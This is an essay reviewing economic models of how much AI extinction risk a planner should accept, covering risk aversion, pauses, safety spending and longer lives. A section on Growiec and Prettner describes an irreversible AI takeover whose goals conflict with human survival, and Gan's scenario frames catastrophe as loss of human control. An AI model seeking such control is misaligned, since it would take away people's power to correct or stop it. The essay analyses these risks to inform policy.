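In the first model, each year of running the AI raises consumption by a proportion g and brings a probability δ of killing everyone. For simplicity, Jones makes all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. If people survive T years' worth of danger, they live at the higher standard for ever, with no further growth. Expected welfare is

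e^(−δT) × N × u(c) / ρ, where c = c₀ × e^(gT)

The first factor is the chance of survival, and c₀ is present consumption. Another year of AI adds g × c × u′(c) to each person's yearly utility, but brings a δ chance of losing u(c), the whole of it. The planner should continue as long as

g × c × u′(c) > δ × u(c)

Dividing both sides by δ × c × u′(c) turns this into g/δ > v(c), so the planner should stop when

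v(c) = g/δ

where v(c) is the value of a life-year in years of consumption. The size of the population and the rate of time preference drop out, because they scale the gain and the loss equally.

Jones takes growth of 10 percent and a yearly extinction risk of 1 percent, a figure he admits is made up. The ratio g/δ is then 10, so the planner should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. Today it is worth about six. With present consumption set to 1, the value of a life-year is

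v(c) = 6 + ln c, for η = 1

v(c) = 7c − 1, for η = 2

Under log utility, a 1 percent rise in consumption adds the same utility at every income. The value of a year of life relative to consumption, v, therefore rises only because life itself gets better, and it rises slowly, with the logarithm of consumption. With risk aversion of η = 2, a person whose consumption doubles gains half as much utility from a further 1 percent rise but values being alive at least as much as before, so v rises almost in proportion to consumption.

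To bring v from 6 to 10, ln c has to reach 4 under log utility, which means a 55-fold rise in consumption. At η = 2, consumption has to reach only 11/7, a rise of 57 percent. Jones's results are:

| η | Years of running the AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 percent, g/δ is 5, which is below the v of 6, so the planner should never switch the AI on, whichever of these values η takes. The break-even risk is 10/6, or about 1.7 percent a year, for every η, because Jones sets all the curves to give a v of 6 today. In this model η determines when to stop the AI but not whether to start it, which depends on v. If a year of life were worth eleven years of consumption instead of six, a risk of 1 percent a year would be too high and every entry in the table would be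 zero.

The case for accepting the 33 percent risk in the first row is fairly weak, because running the AI for 40 years raises expected utility by only 12 percent compared with never starting. Stopping after 20 years would secure 78 percent of that gain, with a total risk of 18 percent. A planner with log utility also accepts more total risk when the AI is safer each year. At a yearly risk of 0.5 percent, this planner would run it for 140 years and accept a 50 percent chance of extinction, while a planner with an η of 2 would run it for 11 years and accept about 5 percent.

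If η is below 1, v can fall as people get richer, and the planner may never have a reason to stop. At η = 0.5 and a yearly risk of 1 percent, expected utility keeps rising for as long as the AI runs, because the survivors' utility grows faster than the probability of survival falls. Tom Houlden mentions a similar puzzle in *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024), which extends Jones's paper. A planner who maximises expected welfare would accept one coin toss after another between extinction and slightly more than double the present total welfare, which most people would see as a reason to distrust the planner.

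Jones's first model also overstates the case for AI, since its only alternative to AI is no growth. Houlden let the economy grow at 2 percent a year whenever the AI was off, and spread the extinction risk over time. Near log utility, with 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk under AI, the optimal running time for the AI fell from 37 years to 15. At η = 2, the planner would no longer start the AI. With a discount rate of 2 percent, a year of AI would leave people permanently 8 percent richer than ordinary growth would. That gain is worth two years of present consumption, but a 1 percent chance of losing the entire future is as bad as losing 3.25 years of present consumption.

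### The highest acceptable risk

Jones's second model allows for ordinary growth. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year for ever. With AI, everyone dies immediately with probability δ, and otherwise consumption grows by 10 percent a year for ever. Write U₀ for total welfare without AI, and U₁ for total welfare with AI if people survive. The planner should adopt AI if (1 − δ) × U₁ is greater than U₀. The risk cutoff, which is the highest one-time probability of extinction worth accepting, is therefore

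δ* = 1 − U₀ / U₁

In other words, the cutoff is the share of a successful AI future's value that people wouldn't have had without AI.

The calculation is easiest for a singularity, by which Jones means an immediate leap to infinite consumption. If η is greater than 1, such a leap gives everyone the maximum utility ū every year. At a total discount rate d, this is worth ū/d per person. Without AI, utility today is below the maximum by 1/(η − 1), but ordinary growth at a rate g₀ narrows the gap each year. The discounted sum of these gaps is

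1/(η − 1) × 1/(d + (η − 1)g₀)

Dividing this sum by ū/d, and using the fact that ū equals v + 1/(η − 1), gives

δ* = 1/(1 + (η − 1)v) × 1/(1 + (η − 1)g₀/d)

With η at 2, v at 6, and both g₀ and d at 2 percent, the cutoff is

1/7 × 1/2 ≈ 7.1 percent

The first fraction is a seventh because infinite wealth would raise a present-day person's yearly utility only from 6 to 7. The second is a half because ordinary growth would eventually deliver half of that gain, after discounting, anyway. Even AI that made everyone infinitely rich immediately wouldn't be worth an 8 percent chance of extinction.

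The table shows Jones's cutoffs, with two further values of η calculated from his formula.

| η | Growth of 10 percent | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (Jones) | 35% | 93% |
| 1.2 | 20% | 38% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 17% |
| 2 (Jones) | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 (Jones) | 1.9% | 2.6% |

Jones used a risk aversion of 1.01 to stand for log utility. At exactly 1, the cutoff for acceptable risk is 36 percent with fast growth and 100 percent with infinite consumption, so in the second case the planner would accept any risk short of certain death. Jones found this result unappealing and saw it as consistent with many economists' preference for values above 1.

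His three values leave out most of the range that the evidence supports. As η rises from 1.2 to 2, the cutoff for fast growth falls from 20 percent to 5, so a planner who knows only that η is in this range can't say whether a 10 percent risk of extinction is acceptable. Utility also has a ceiling when η is 1.01, though a very high one, so the existence of a ceiling can't by itself explain the contrast between 93 and 7 percent.

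In an interview with Stanford GSB Insights (2024), Jones said that 10 percent growth "would be just as good as a singularity" because everyone would become as rich as Bill Gates. This is roughly true if risk aversion (η) is high. At η = 2, 10 percent growth gives two thirds of the welfare gain from infinite consumption, and at η = 3 it gives nearly three quarters. When η is close to 1 (log utility), infinite consumption is worth far more than 10 percent growth. Jones also cautioned that his results are neither predictions nor policy recommendations.

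None of these cutoffs allows for AI lengthening people's lives, which would raise them sharply.

### Other assumptions behind the cutoff

The value of a life-year and the discount rate are both uncertain, and each can change the cutoff severalfold. Official US values for a life-year imply a v of up to 37.

| Assumptions | η = 1, growth of 10 percent | η = 2, growth of 10 percent | η = 2, infinite consumption |
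|---|---|---|---|
| v = 6, d = 2% | 36% | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| v = 11, d = 2% | 25% | 2.8% | 4.2% |
| v = 37, d = 2% | 9.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| v = 6, d = 0.5% | 62% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| v = 6, d = 4% | 24% | 5.7% | 9.5% |

A higher value of life lowers every cutoff. Caring more about the distant future has opposite effects in the first two columns. Under log utility, the advantage of faster growth keeps increasing for as long as growth lasts, so a patient planner accepts more risk to get it. At η = 2, people in the distant future would be rich even with ordinary growth, so AI would add little to their welfare compared with what extinction would take away, and a patient planner accepts less risk. Houlden points out that extinction risks from other sources work like a higher discount rate.

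New goods could matter more than either assumption. Houlden suggests representing them as a rise in ū, the ceiling on utility. If a successful AI raised the ceiling by 10 percent and immediately brought everyone up to it, the cutoff at η = 2 would rise from 7.1 to 16 percent. If AI doubled the ceiling, the cutoff would be 54 percent. Someone who believes in sharply diminishing returns to existing goods could therefore still favour taking a large risk of extinction.

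Other economists have used the same family of utility curves and found far less tolerance for risk. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compared growth of 1.75 percent without AI with growth of up to 40 percent after an AI takeover. They also calculated how long humanity would have to survive for the extra growth to be worthwhile if extinction were certain to follow. At 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, humanity would have to survive for 20 years if η is 0.7, 42 years if it is 1, 196 years if it is 1.5, and 379 years if it is 2. They conclude that a planner should tolerate almost no risk of immediate extinction at an η of 1.5 or 2. Under the same growth and discounting assumptions, their formula gives a cutoff of about 0.3 percent at an η of 1.5, whereas Jones's method gives 10 percent for somewhat slower growth.

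Most of the difference comes from Growiec and Prettner's assumption about the value of being alive, not from η. They set utility to zero at a minimum level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times this minimum. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, life would be worth living on anything above 85 cents a year. At η = 1.5, people today would already have more than 99 percent of the highest possible utility, and a year of life would be worth over 400 years of consumption. Nobody pays close to that rate to avoid small risks of death, so Growiec and Prettner's near-zero cutoffs for acceptable extinction risk look too low.

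Evidence on the value of life can also raise the cutoff. *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (Lashkari 2023) uses research on how the value of life rises with income to put η between about 0.3 and 0.8. If η is 0.8 or lower, permanent 10 percent growth gives infinite welfare in Jones's second model even after discounting, so the cutoff is 100 percent. This result is hard to believe, because it implies that a society should accept near-certain extinction in exchange for 10 percent growth.

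### Extinction as the sum of individual deaths

In Jones's model, a 10 percent chance of human extinction is exactly as bad as the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person has a 10 percent chance of dying either way. Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree and that their view could lead to more cautious cutoffs. If extinction counted as twice as bad as the lost lives alone, the cutoff for infinite consumption at η = 2 would fall from 7.1 to 3.7 percent.

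Growiec and Prettner offer an evolutionary reason for treating shared risks differently from individual ones. When some individuals die, the survivors can have more children, but extinction leaves no survivors. Natural selection should therefore make people more averse to dangers that everyone shares than to equally large dangers that strike individuals separately. They also warn that a few political leaders and company executives with unusually little fear of such risks may make the decisions about AI. An η estimated from the saving of ordinary households would then be a poor predictor of those decisions, though it could still be a good guide to what they should be.

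Public spending on asteroid defence seems to suggest the opposite. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, estimated that US efforts since 2015 have halved the asteroid risk. Over ten years, this reduces the chance of losing the whole US population by about 1.2 in 100,000, at a cost of roughly $3 billion. With 340 million people at risk, that saves about 4,000 lives on average, at around $750,000 each. The benchmark she takes from Jones's later work on safety spending is ten times that cost per life.

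People may therefore care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths, but Chevalier gives other explanations that seem more likely. The public can't easily judge whether the government is spending enough on such improbable events. Deflecting an asteroid also protects other countries, so each country has a reason to let others pay. In a 2023 survey she cites, only 9 percent of American adults thought NASA should stay out of asteroid defence.

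Adding up lives also makes the answer depend on how many people would live in a successful future. The blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, assumed that AI would raise population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year and make everyone infinitely rich. The cutoff was then 52 percent, since additional people, unlike additional income, don't run into diminishing returns. It fell to 36 percent if total welfare rose only with the logarithm of the population, and to 8 percent with even stronger diminishing returns. The 36 percent figure isn't reliable, because harsimony sets today's population to 1 in that version, whose logarithm is zero, and so gives no value to the people who already exist.

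Online critics also doubted that everyone would share equally in the gains. If half the population saw only ordinary growth while everyone faced the full extinction risk, the cutoff for infinite consumption at η = 2 would again fall to 3.7 percent.

### AI now, later or never

The cutoff compares adopting AI now with never having it. If society could instead adopt AI later, a risk below the cutoff would not by itself justify adopting it now. Jones notes that it may be best to wait until the risk can be lowered, and that calculations like his apply once it can't be reduced any further.

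A simple model shows how the choice changes. Suppose AI would multiply consumption by X for good, with a one-time extinction risk δ that falls the longer society waits. Ignore ordinary growth. By waiting a year, the planner gives up a year of abundance that people would have enjoyed with probability 1 − δ, and gets a year at today's standard instead. In return, the whole abundant future, worth u(X)/d, becomes a little more likely. Waiting is worthwhile if

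yearly fall in risk > d × (δ* − δ)

where δ* is the cutoff for the leap, 1 − u(1)/u(X). For a hundredfold leap with a present risk of 5 percent and a discount rate of 2 percent, the results are:

| | η = 1 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest acceptable risk if the alternative is never | 43% | 14% | 7.7% |
| Yearly fall in risk that justifies waiting, in percentage points | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

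At every η in the table, the planner would accept a 5 percent risk of extinction if the only alternative were never having AI. But at η = 2, a planner who could reduce the risk to 4.8 percent by waiting a year should wait. This small reduction is enough because a year of abundance is worth little compared with the entire future that extinction would take away.

How long to wait depends on how quickly the risk falls. Suppose the risk starts at 5 percent and halves every five years. A planner with log utility (η = 1) should launch immediately. At η = 2, the planner should wait about seven years, until the risk is 1.8 percent, and at η = 3 almost twelve years, until it is 1 percent. A high η therefore strengthens the case for caution in deciding both whether to launch and when, because a smaller welfare gain from abundance justifies less risk and means that less is lost by waiting.

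Houlden's own results on pauses seem to contradict this. He considered a six-month pause that would reduce the yearly risk from running AI from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent, assuming 30 percent growth while the AI runs. The pause improved welfare only when η was relatively low and either the discount rate was low or the risk fell by the larger amount. Gains reached 3.27 percent of the value of the future, and losses were around 0.4 percent.

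This happens because Houlden's planner can switch the AI off. Under Jones's stopping rule, with 30 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, a planner with log utility would run the AI for 80 years, while one with an η of 2 would run it for only five. A small reduction in yearly risk is worth much more over 80 years than over five. If society can't switch AI off after launch, a planner with a high η can't limit the danger by running it only briefly, and so has more reason to make it safe first.

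Houlden also calculated the best length of pause if each year of waiting reduced the yearly risk by 10 or 20 percent. In one case, the planner should wait 13 years, until the risk had fallen from 1 percent a year to 0.27 percent. He originally found that many planners shouldn't pause at all. In August 2025, he reported that his code had found only local optima and that a corrected version recommended pauses in some further cases, so the zero-year pauses in his original table are unreliable.

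Waiting could also help by revealing how dangerous AI is. Lashkari criticised Jones's approach for leaving out such learning and treating the probability of disaster as known. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that launching AI carries a 20 percent risk of extinction, and otherwise it is safe. The average risk is 5 percent, well below the 14 percent cutoff for a hundredfold leap at η = 2. But if a year of research would show whether AI is safe or carries the 20 percent risk, the planner should still wait, because a 20 percent risk would be a reason never to launch. The net gain from waiting would be worth more than four years of present consumption per person. Under log utility, the planner would launch even at 20 percent, so the year would be wasted on research that couldn't change the decision.

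Delay can do more harm if people now alive would die before AI could save them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting for the sake of existing people.

All of these calculations assume that waiting makes AI safer or reveals something about the risk. Gan distinguishes the danger of operating a powerful AI system, which accumulates every month, from the danger of building a stronger one, which comes with each advance. If developers make the same advances more slowly and learn nothing about safety, each advance is just as dangerous and people are exposed to existing systems for longer. In Jones's first model, the danger depends only on how much growth people take from AI, so postponing that growth without improving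 safety would leave the total risk unchanged.

In Gan's main scenario, a company that starts with safety research and reaches each stage of development at most a year late can reduce the probability of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control, from 75 percent to 8 percent. The 75 percent comes from an example by the AI Futures Project. A planner with an η of 2 would refuse to launch a hundredfold leap at a 75 percent risk, but at 8 percent would prefer it to never having AI. The size of this reduction depends on how much protection each month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured.

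## Models in which society chooses the pace of growth and the spending on safety

The calculations so far treated extinction risk as either fixed or falling while people waited. A society can also pay to reduce the risk, and richer people will pay more because they need the money less. A high η therefore reduces the welfare lost by waiting, but it also means that growth improves safety. If the world is already dangerous, faster growth can lower the total risk.

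### Danger that already exists

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, ask whether faster technological progress makes a catastrophe more likely over the whole future. By catastrophe they mean human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. Its probability in any one year is the hazard rate, δ, which depends on the technology people have. Adding up the hazard rates of all future years gives cumulative risk, and

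probability of survival = e^(−cumulative risk)

If the hazard rate stayed at 0.1 percent a year forever, humanity would have a 90 percent chance of surviving the next century, a 37 percent chance of surviving the next thousand years, and no chance of surviving indefinitely. Indefinite survival is possible only if the hazard rate falls fast enough that its sum over all future years is finite.

Permanent stagnation is safe only if present technology is perfectly safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The yearly danger might be much lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs again, and repeating the century enough times would presumably end in catastrophe.

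Suppose the world passes through the same stages of technology more quickly. Each stage is as dangerous per year as before, but the world spends fewer years in it, so cumulative risk falls. This holds even if the next stage is more dangerous than the present one, because the world would have to pass through it anyway.

The argument requires everything that affects safety to speed up together. Suppose instead that safety tools improve at a fixed pace, regardless of the rest of technology, so that the hazard rate is proportional to A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and t is time in years. Cumulative risk is then finite if technology grows with the square root of time, but infinite if it grows with time to the power of 1.5, which makes catastrophe certain. Supporters of a pause in AI development similarly believe that the capabilities of AI are advancing faster than the research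 needed to control it.

### What richer people pay for safety

Passing through dangerous stages quickly helps only if safer ones follow. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect them. In their model, people can consume at most A, but they may give up some of it for safety, for example by banning risky production methods or by paying for pandemic detection. If they keep a share q, then in the version that Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate

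c = A × q

δ = δ̄ × A × q²

where δ̄ is a constant. Without any sacrifice, q is 1 and the hazard rate rises in step with technology. If people instead hold their consumption steady while technology doubles, q halves and so does the hazard rate.

A planner chooses q each year. Consuming 1 percent more adds c^(1−η) hundredths of a unit of utility, but it raises the hazard rate by 2 percent and so puts more of the future at risk. If V is the expected discounted value of that future, the two effects balance when

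δ = c^(1−η) / (2V)

While people are poor, extra consumption is worth more to them than extra safety, so the planner leaves q at 1 and the hazard rate rises as technology advances. Once they are rich enough, the planner starts to restrict consumption and the hazard rate falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, by analogy with pollution, which rises as a country industrialises and falls once its people can afford to clean it up. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) interprets the sharp rise in research spending on alternative energy as a shift of this kind.

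Whether the hazard rate falls fast enough to keep cumulative risk finite depends on η. If η is greater than 1, c^(1−η) shrinks towards zero as people get richer, while V approaches a ceiling. The hazard rate then falls by a steady percentage each year, and cumulative risk is finite. Under log utility (η = 1), c^(1−η) is always 1 and V grows in proportion to time, so the hazard rate falls only as 1/t, which is too slow to keep cumulative risk finite. If η is below 1, c^(1−η) and V eventually grow at the same rate, so the hazard rate settles at a constant level.

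With technology growing by 2 percent a year and a discount rate of 2 percent, their formulas give these long-run results:

| η | Growth of consumption | Hazard rate | Chance of surviving indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1% a year | settles at 0.2% a year | zero |
| 1 | 1% a year | falls as 1/t | zero |
| 1.5 | 0.8% a year | falls by 0.4% a year | above zero |
| 2 | 0.67% a year | falls by 0.67% a year | above zero |
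| 3 | 0.5% a year | falls by 1% a year | above zero |

Crossing the threshold at η = 1 makes less difference than the last column suggests. At an η of 1.1, the hazard rate would eventually halve only about once every 700 years, which would do little to protect anyone alive in the next few centuries.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main simulation sets η to 1.5 and starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. The hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year today and peaks about 25 years from now at just under 0.2 percent. In the simulation, humanity has a 65 percent chance of surviving from today onwards. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would skip ten years of danger and raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. Nobody spends anything on safety until the hazard rate peaks, which they acknowledge is unappealing. A different assumption about the first dollars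 spent on safety would remove this feature without changing the long-run results.

According to a *Summary* of his paper, the philosopher David Thorstad criticised an earlier version of the model for making consumption the source of danger, when new technology seems the more likely source. In the newer version, technology raises the hazard rate directly unless people restrict its use, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this answers the criticism. The model still assumes that people could always make the world safer by putting all further growth into safety. This might not be true if a single careless user of a technology could cause a catastrophe.

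### What existing danger means for a pause

A high η doesn't always favour delay, because each year of waiting is also another year of exposure to nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics and other existing dangers. Take the earlier example of AI that would multiply consumption by a hundred at a 5 percent risk of extinction. Now suppose the world already faces a 0.1 percent risk each year, and that a successful AI would end it. Waiting a year then has to reduce the AI risk by more to be worthwhile:

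| | η = 1 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in AI risk that justifies a year's wait, no other dangers | 0.77 points | 0.18 points | 0.05 points |
| With an existing risk of 0.1 percent a year | 0.86 points | 0.28 points | 0.15 points |

Under log utility, the existing danger adds little to the welfare cost of waiting compared with the lost income. At η = 3, it accounts for almost two thirds of that cost. People who expect little welfare from abundance should therefore worry less about the income lost to a pause and more about what else could go wrong in the meantime. Even so, if the starting risk is 5 percent, a reduction of 0.15 points is a small amount to require from a year of serious safety research.

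Faster progress does less to reduce risk when the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than from having them. In the AI model of Jones (2024), for example, speed makes no difference to the total risk. Running many experiments at once could also make each one more dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that faster progress still lowers cumulative risk if people are already spending on safety and respond to the extra danger by spending more. With the exponent of 2 on q, a brief acceleration lowers risk at η = 2 unless doubling the speed would, before any change in policy, multiply the yearly danger by more than eight. At η = 3, the limit is four. A higher η makes the condition stricter here because cutting consumption hurts more, so people add less safety in response.

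This result depends on safety measures that protect against several dangers at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases, for example, works as well for ten risky biology experiments as for one, whereas each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. If all danger came from new developments, stopping development altogether would be safest.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025, December version) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth raises consumption and lowers cumulative risk, so society faces no trade-off. A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an article for business readers, adds that the best rate may be finite if faster experimentation is more dangerous, but remains above zero as long as existing technology poses any risk. 2PM concludes that caution should mean steering development rather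 than slowing it. This goes too far, because the best rate could be above zero and still be well below the pace at which AI companies are now advancing.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also stress that they are not arguing against regulating dangerous technologies, since growth reduces risk in their model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner. They assume that policy is optimal or eventually will be. If governments ignore the danger however rich their citizens become, the hazard rate may never fall, and growth may simply bring more dangerous technology sooner.

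### How much to spend on safety

Even if AI is coming, a society can decide how much to spend on making it safe. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) begins by comparing AI to the Covid-19 pandemic. Covid-19 carried a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, and Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's GDP by limiting economic activity. Many experts think AI poses at least as large a risk over the next decade. Jones doesn't claim that 4 percent was the right amount. In earlier work with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he estimated that Americans would have given up 28 percent of GDP to avoid the pandemic, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44 percent.

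The value that ordinary safety policy places on a life also supports high spending on safety. US agencies put it at around $10 million, so removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the GDP per person of about $85,000. If the danger is ten to twenty years away, people could justify spending 5 to 10 percent of income a year until then, provided that the money removed the risk.

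In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for a period of several years. At the end of it, everyone either dies or survives to enjoy the rest of their lives. Spending a share s of income is best when

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which extinction risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is what the remaining years are worth in years of present consumption. Dividing $10 million by consumption of $56,000 a person gives about 180. Over 40 remaining years this makes each year worth 4.5 years of consumption, somewhat less than the 6 in his earlier work. With deliberately low guesses of 0.01 for effectiveness and 1 percent for the risk, the right-hand side is

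0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8 percent

For the full calculation, Jones assumes that each further dollar removes less risk than the one before and that money can't remove all of it. He sets η at 2 and the yearly discount rate at about 1 percent, and varies the rest:

| | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk without safety spending | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share of the risk that spending could ever remove | 50% | 0 to 100% |
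| Part of that share removed by spending one year's GDP | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

At the baseline values, society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP on safety every year for ten years. When Jones draws the values at random from these ranges, the optimal share averages above 8 percent and is at least 1 percent in most cases. Jones places no value on future generations in these calculations. One percent of American GDP is around $290 billion. Toby Ord estimated that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risks of all kinds, although his figure leaves out the cost of regulation and of measures that also serve other purposes.

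With the other baseline values in Jones's model unchanged, the best amount to spend on safety is zero if the extinction risk is below about 0.24 percent, or if spending a whole year's GDP would remove less than about 15 percent of the removable risk. Nobody knows how much risk such spending would remove, and Jones's range for its effectiveness is an assumption. But his baseline risk is lower than the median estimate in a survey he cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, which was 5 or 10 percent depending on the question. At a risk of 5 percent, the best amount under his formula is about a third of GDP.

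Jones doesn't vary η. Recalculating his baseline with other values, and with richer people, shows that η matters little at today's income but a great deal later:

| Yearly spending on safety, as a percentage of today's income | η = 1 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At today's income | 18 | 16 | 14 |
| If people were twice as rich | 30 | 37 | 42 |
| If people were ten times as rich | 59 | 87 | 117 |

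All three curves value a year of life equally today, and a higher η slightly reduces present spending because it makes cutting consumption more painful. Once people are richer, they miss the money less if η is higher. The last row assumes that a dollar will buy as much safety as it does now. Someone ten times as rich would still spend only 6 to 12 percent of their own income, because most of the danger that money can remove would be gone by then.

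The prospect of future wealth affects the value of surviving much less than the wealth people already have. Jones does not count AI's benefits when he values life. Counting a hundredfold rise in consumption would roughly double the value of surviving under log utility, but would raise it by only 22 percent at η = 2.

Spending and delay can both make AI safer, and η affects which of them reduces welfare less. Ignoring discounting, ten years of spending at the levels in the table's first row would reduce welfare as much as delaying a hundredfold leap by five months at η = 1, almost two years at η = 2, and three and a half years at η = 3. Someone with a high η should therefore be more willing to wait than to make large sacrifices now, if both would remove the same risk.

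### A takeover that nobody can reverse

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the planner can tighten safety policy after people have become rich. Growiec and Prettner describe a future in which that would be too late. They expect that once AI outperforms people at every economically valuable task, it will take over most decisions, partly because companies that kept slower human decision-makers would lose to those that didn't. They treat this takeover as irreversible.

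In their best scenario, which they call cornucopia, the AI's goals match human interests and the economy grows as fast as computing hardware, historically 20 to 30 percent a year. In the others, the AI's goals conflict with human survival. Extinction might follow immediately. It could also come later, through a random event after danger had built up unnoticed, or when the AI gained new information or a new capability.

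They find that a planner would pay a great deal to make these outcomes less likely, and would often prefer never to build such AI if the risk can't be eliminated. This preference can reverse only if utility has no upper limit, which with constant-elasticity utility means an η of 1 or below. The gains from cornucopia can then grow large enough to outweigh extinction, but the planner would still pay heavily for safety. Their model puts the value of being alive far higher than people's own choices suggest, so it probably overstates how much caution is justified at any given η.

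An irreversible takeover would remove much of the benefit that growth brings in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. People a hundred times as rich as today might be willing to give up most of their consumption for safety, but after a takeover they could no longer buy any. The protection would have to be in place beforehand, when incomes were still roughly at today's level and each dollar spent on safety meant a larger loss of welfare than it would for richer people. Jones's estimates for today's income are therefore more relevant than forecasts of how much safety rich descendants will want.

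### Extinction risk and impatience

Public awareness of the danger might not lead to more spending on safety. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that it makes people more impatient, because someone who may not live to enjoy the future has less reason to invest in it. Their model has a yearly risk m that a person dies individually and a yearly risk M that everyone dies together. For people who care only about themselves, both risks count equally, and the discount rate is approximately

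m + M

People who care about their descendants can partly protect themselves against individual death by having children. If b is the birth rate, a family that values all its members equally has a discount rate of roughly

m + M − b

In a stable population, births offset deaths and only M remains, since extinction would kill the children too.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that a greater threat of extinction reduces the incentive to prevent it, and suggest this as one reason why societies spend so little on preventing catastrophes. Whether the incentive really falls depends on what prevention achieves. Suppose people discount the future at 1 percent for other reasons, so that the future is worth 1/(1% + M) years at the present standard:

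| | Yearly extinction risk of 0.1% | Yearly extinction risk of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the whole future, in years at the present standard | 91 | 33 |
| Gain from reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points | 9 | 1.1 |
| Gain from halving the risk | 4 | 17 |

A policy that removes a fixed amount of risk is worth less in the more dangerous world, because people there probably won't survive the remaining risk for long, but a policy that halves the risk is worth more there. Jones assumes that spending removes a share of a danger that people face only once, so the spending he recommends rises with the risk. The paradox fits a world with many persistent dangers better than it fits a single transition to advanced AI.

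### The price of safety research in AI services

Jones measures the sacrifice made for safety as lost income, while Gan measures it as services that an AI company's customers go without. In Gan's model, a regulator promises that the monthly risk of catastrophe will stay below a ceiling, close to the 1 percent that the AI Futures Project has suggested, and that the company will reach every stage of development at most twelve months late.

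In the main scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without further safety research, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. If the company devotes all its computing power to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the total is a little over 17 months. Full-speed development takes 18 months, and the permitted delay extends that to 30. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can make the model safe enough within those 30 months.

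Among the policies that do safety research first, the one with the smallest loss gives up 4.1 percent of the value of five years' service. Because value rises only with the square root of service, this is as bad as cutting service by 8 percent in every month. The strictest version loses 13 percent, which is equivalent to a 24 percent cut.

These percentages measure lost service value, not lost welfare. Gan reports service value separately from the risk of catastrophe and doesn't convert one into the other. His square root describes how customers value more service from a single company, whereas η covers consumption of every kind. To convert his figures into welfare, we would need to know how much of people's consumption depends on these services and how rich people are when they lose them. An 8 percent cut could matter a great deal if the services included medical care for poor people, but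 very little if they mostly added to what rich people already had.

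## Longer and healthier lives as benefits that do not satiate with income

Someone a hundred times as rich as people are today may gain little from more consumption, but would still value another year of life in which to enjoy what they have. If advanced AI would cure diseases or slow ageing, delaying it could do much more harm than the loss of income alone. The size of the harm depends on how many years AI medicine would add, how much people care about distant years, and whether the planner counts people who don't yet exist.

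### Why richer people value extra years more

An extra year of life adds that year's total utility, even when more consumption would add little. At η = 2, a hundredfold rise in consumption is worth only 0.99 years of present consumption for each year it lasts, but one more year of life at that higher level is worth 6.99 years of present consumption.

Richer people would give up a larger share of their consumption for extra years of life, as they would to prevent deaths. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, a person with 40 years left would today accept a permanent consumption cut of about 13 percent to gain a 41st year, at η = 2. A person a hundred times as rich would accept a cut of 94 percent. Under log utility the share rises only from 14 to 23 percent, because a rich person would still miss the lost consumption.

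Robert Hall and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to medicine in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007). As Bostrom summarises their argument, the marginal utility of consumption falls rapidly as societies get richer, while extra years of life remain valuable. Rich societies therefore spend a growing share of GDP on extending life.

Better health also avoids the diminishing returns built into u(c), up to a point. Relief from chronic pain improves every hour of a person's life, whatever their income. But medicine can't improve on perfect health, whereas it can keep adding years of life.

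### Halving the death rate

Jones added longer life to his model of a one-time choice between adopting AI and never having it. Without AI, 1 percent of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. A successful AI halves the death rate to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. The first and last columns below show his cutoffs for acceptable extinction risk when AI also raises growth from 2 to 10 percent. The middle column uses his formula but leaves growth at 2 percent.

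| η | Faster growth only | Longer life only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 28% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 26% | 29% |
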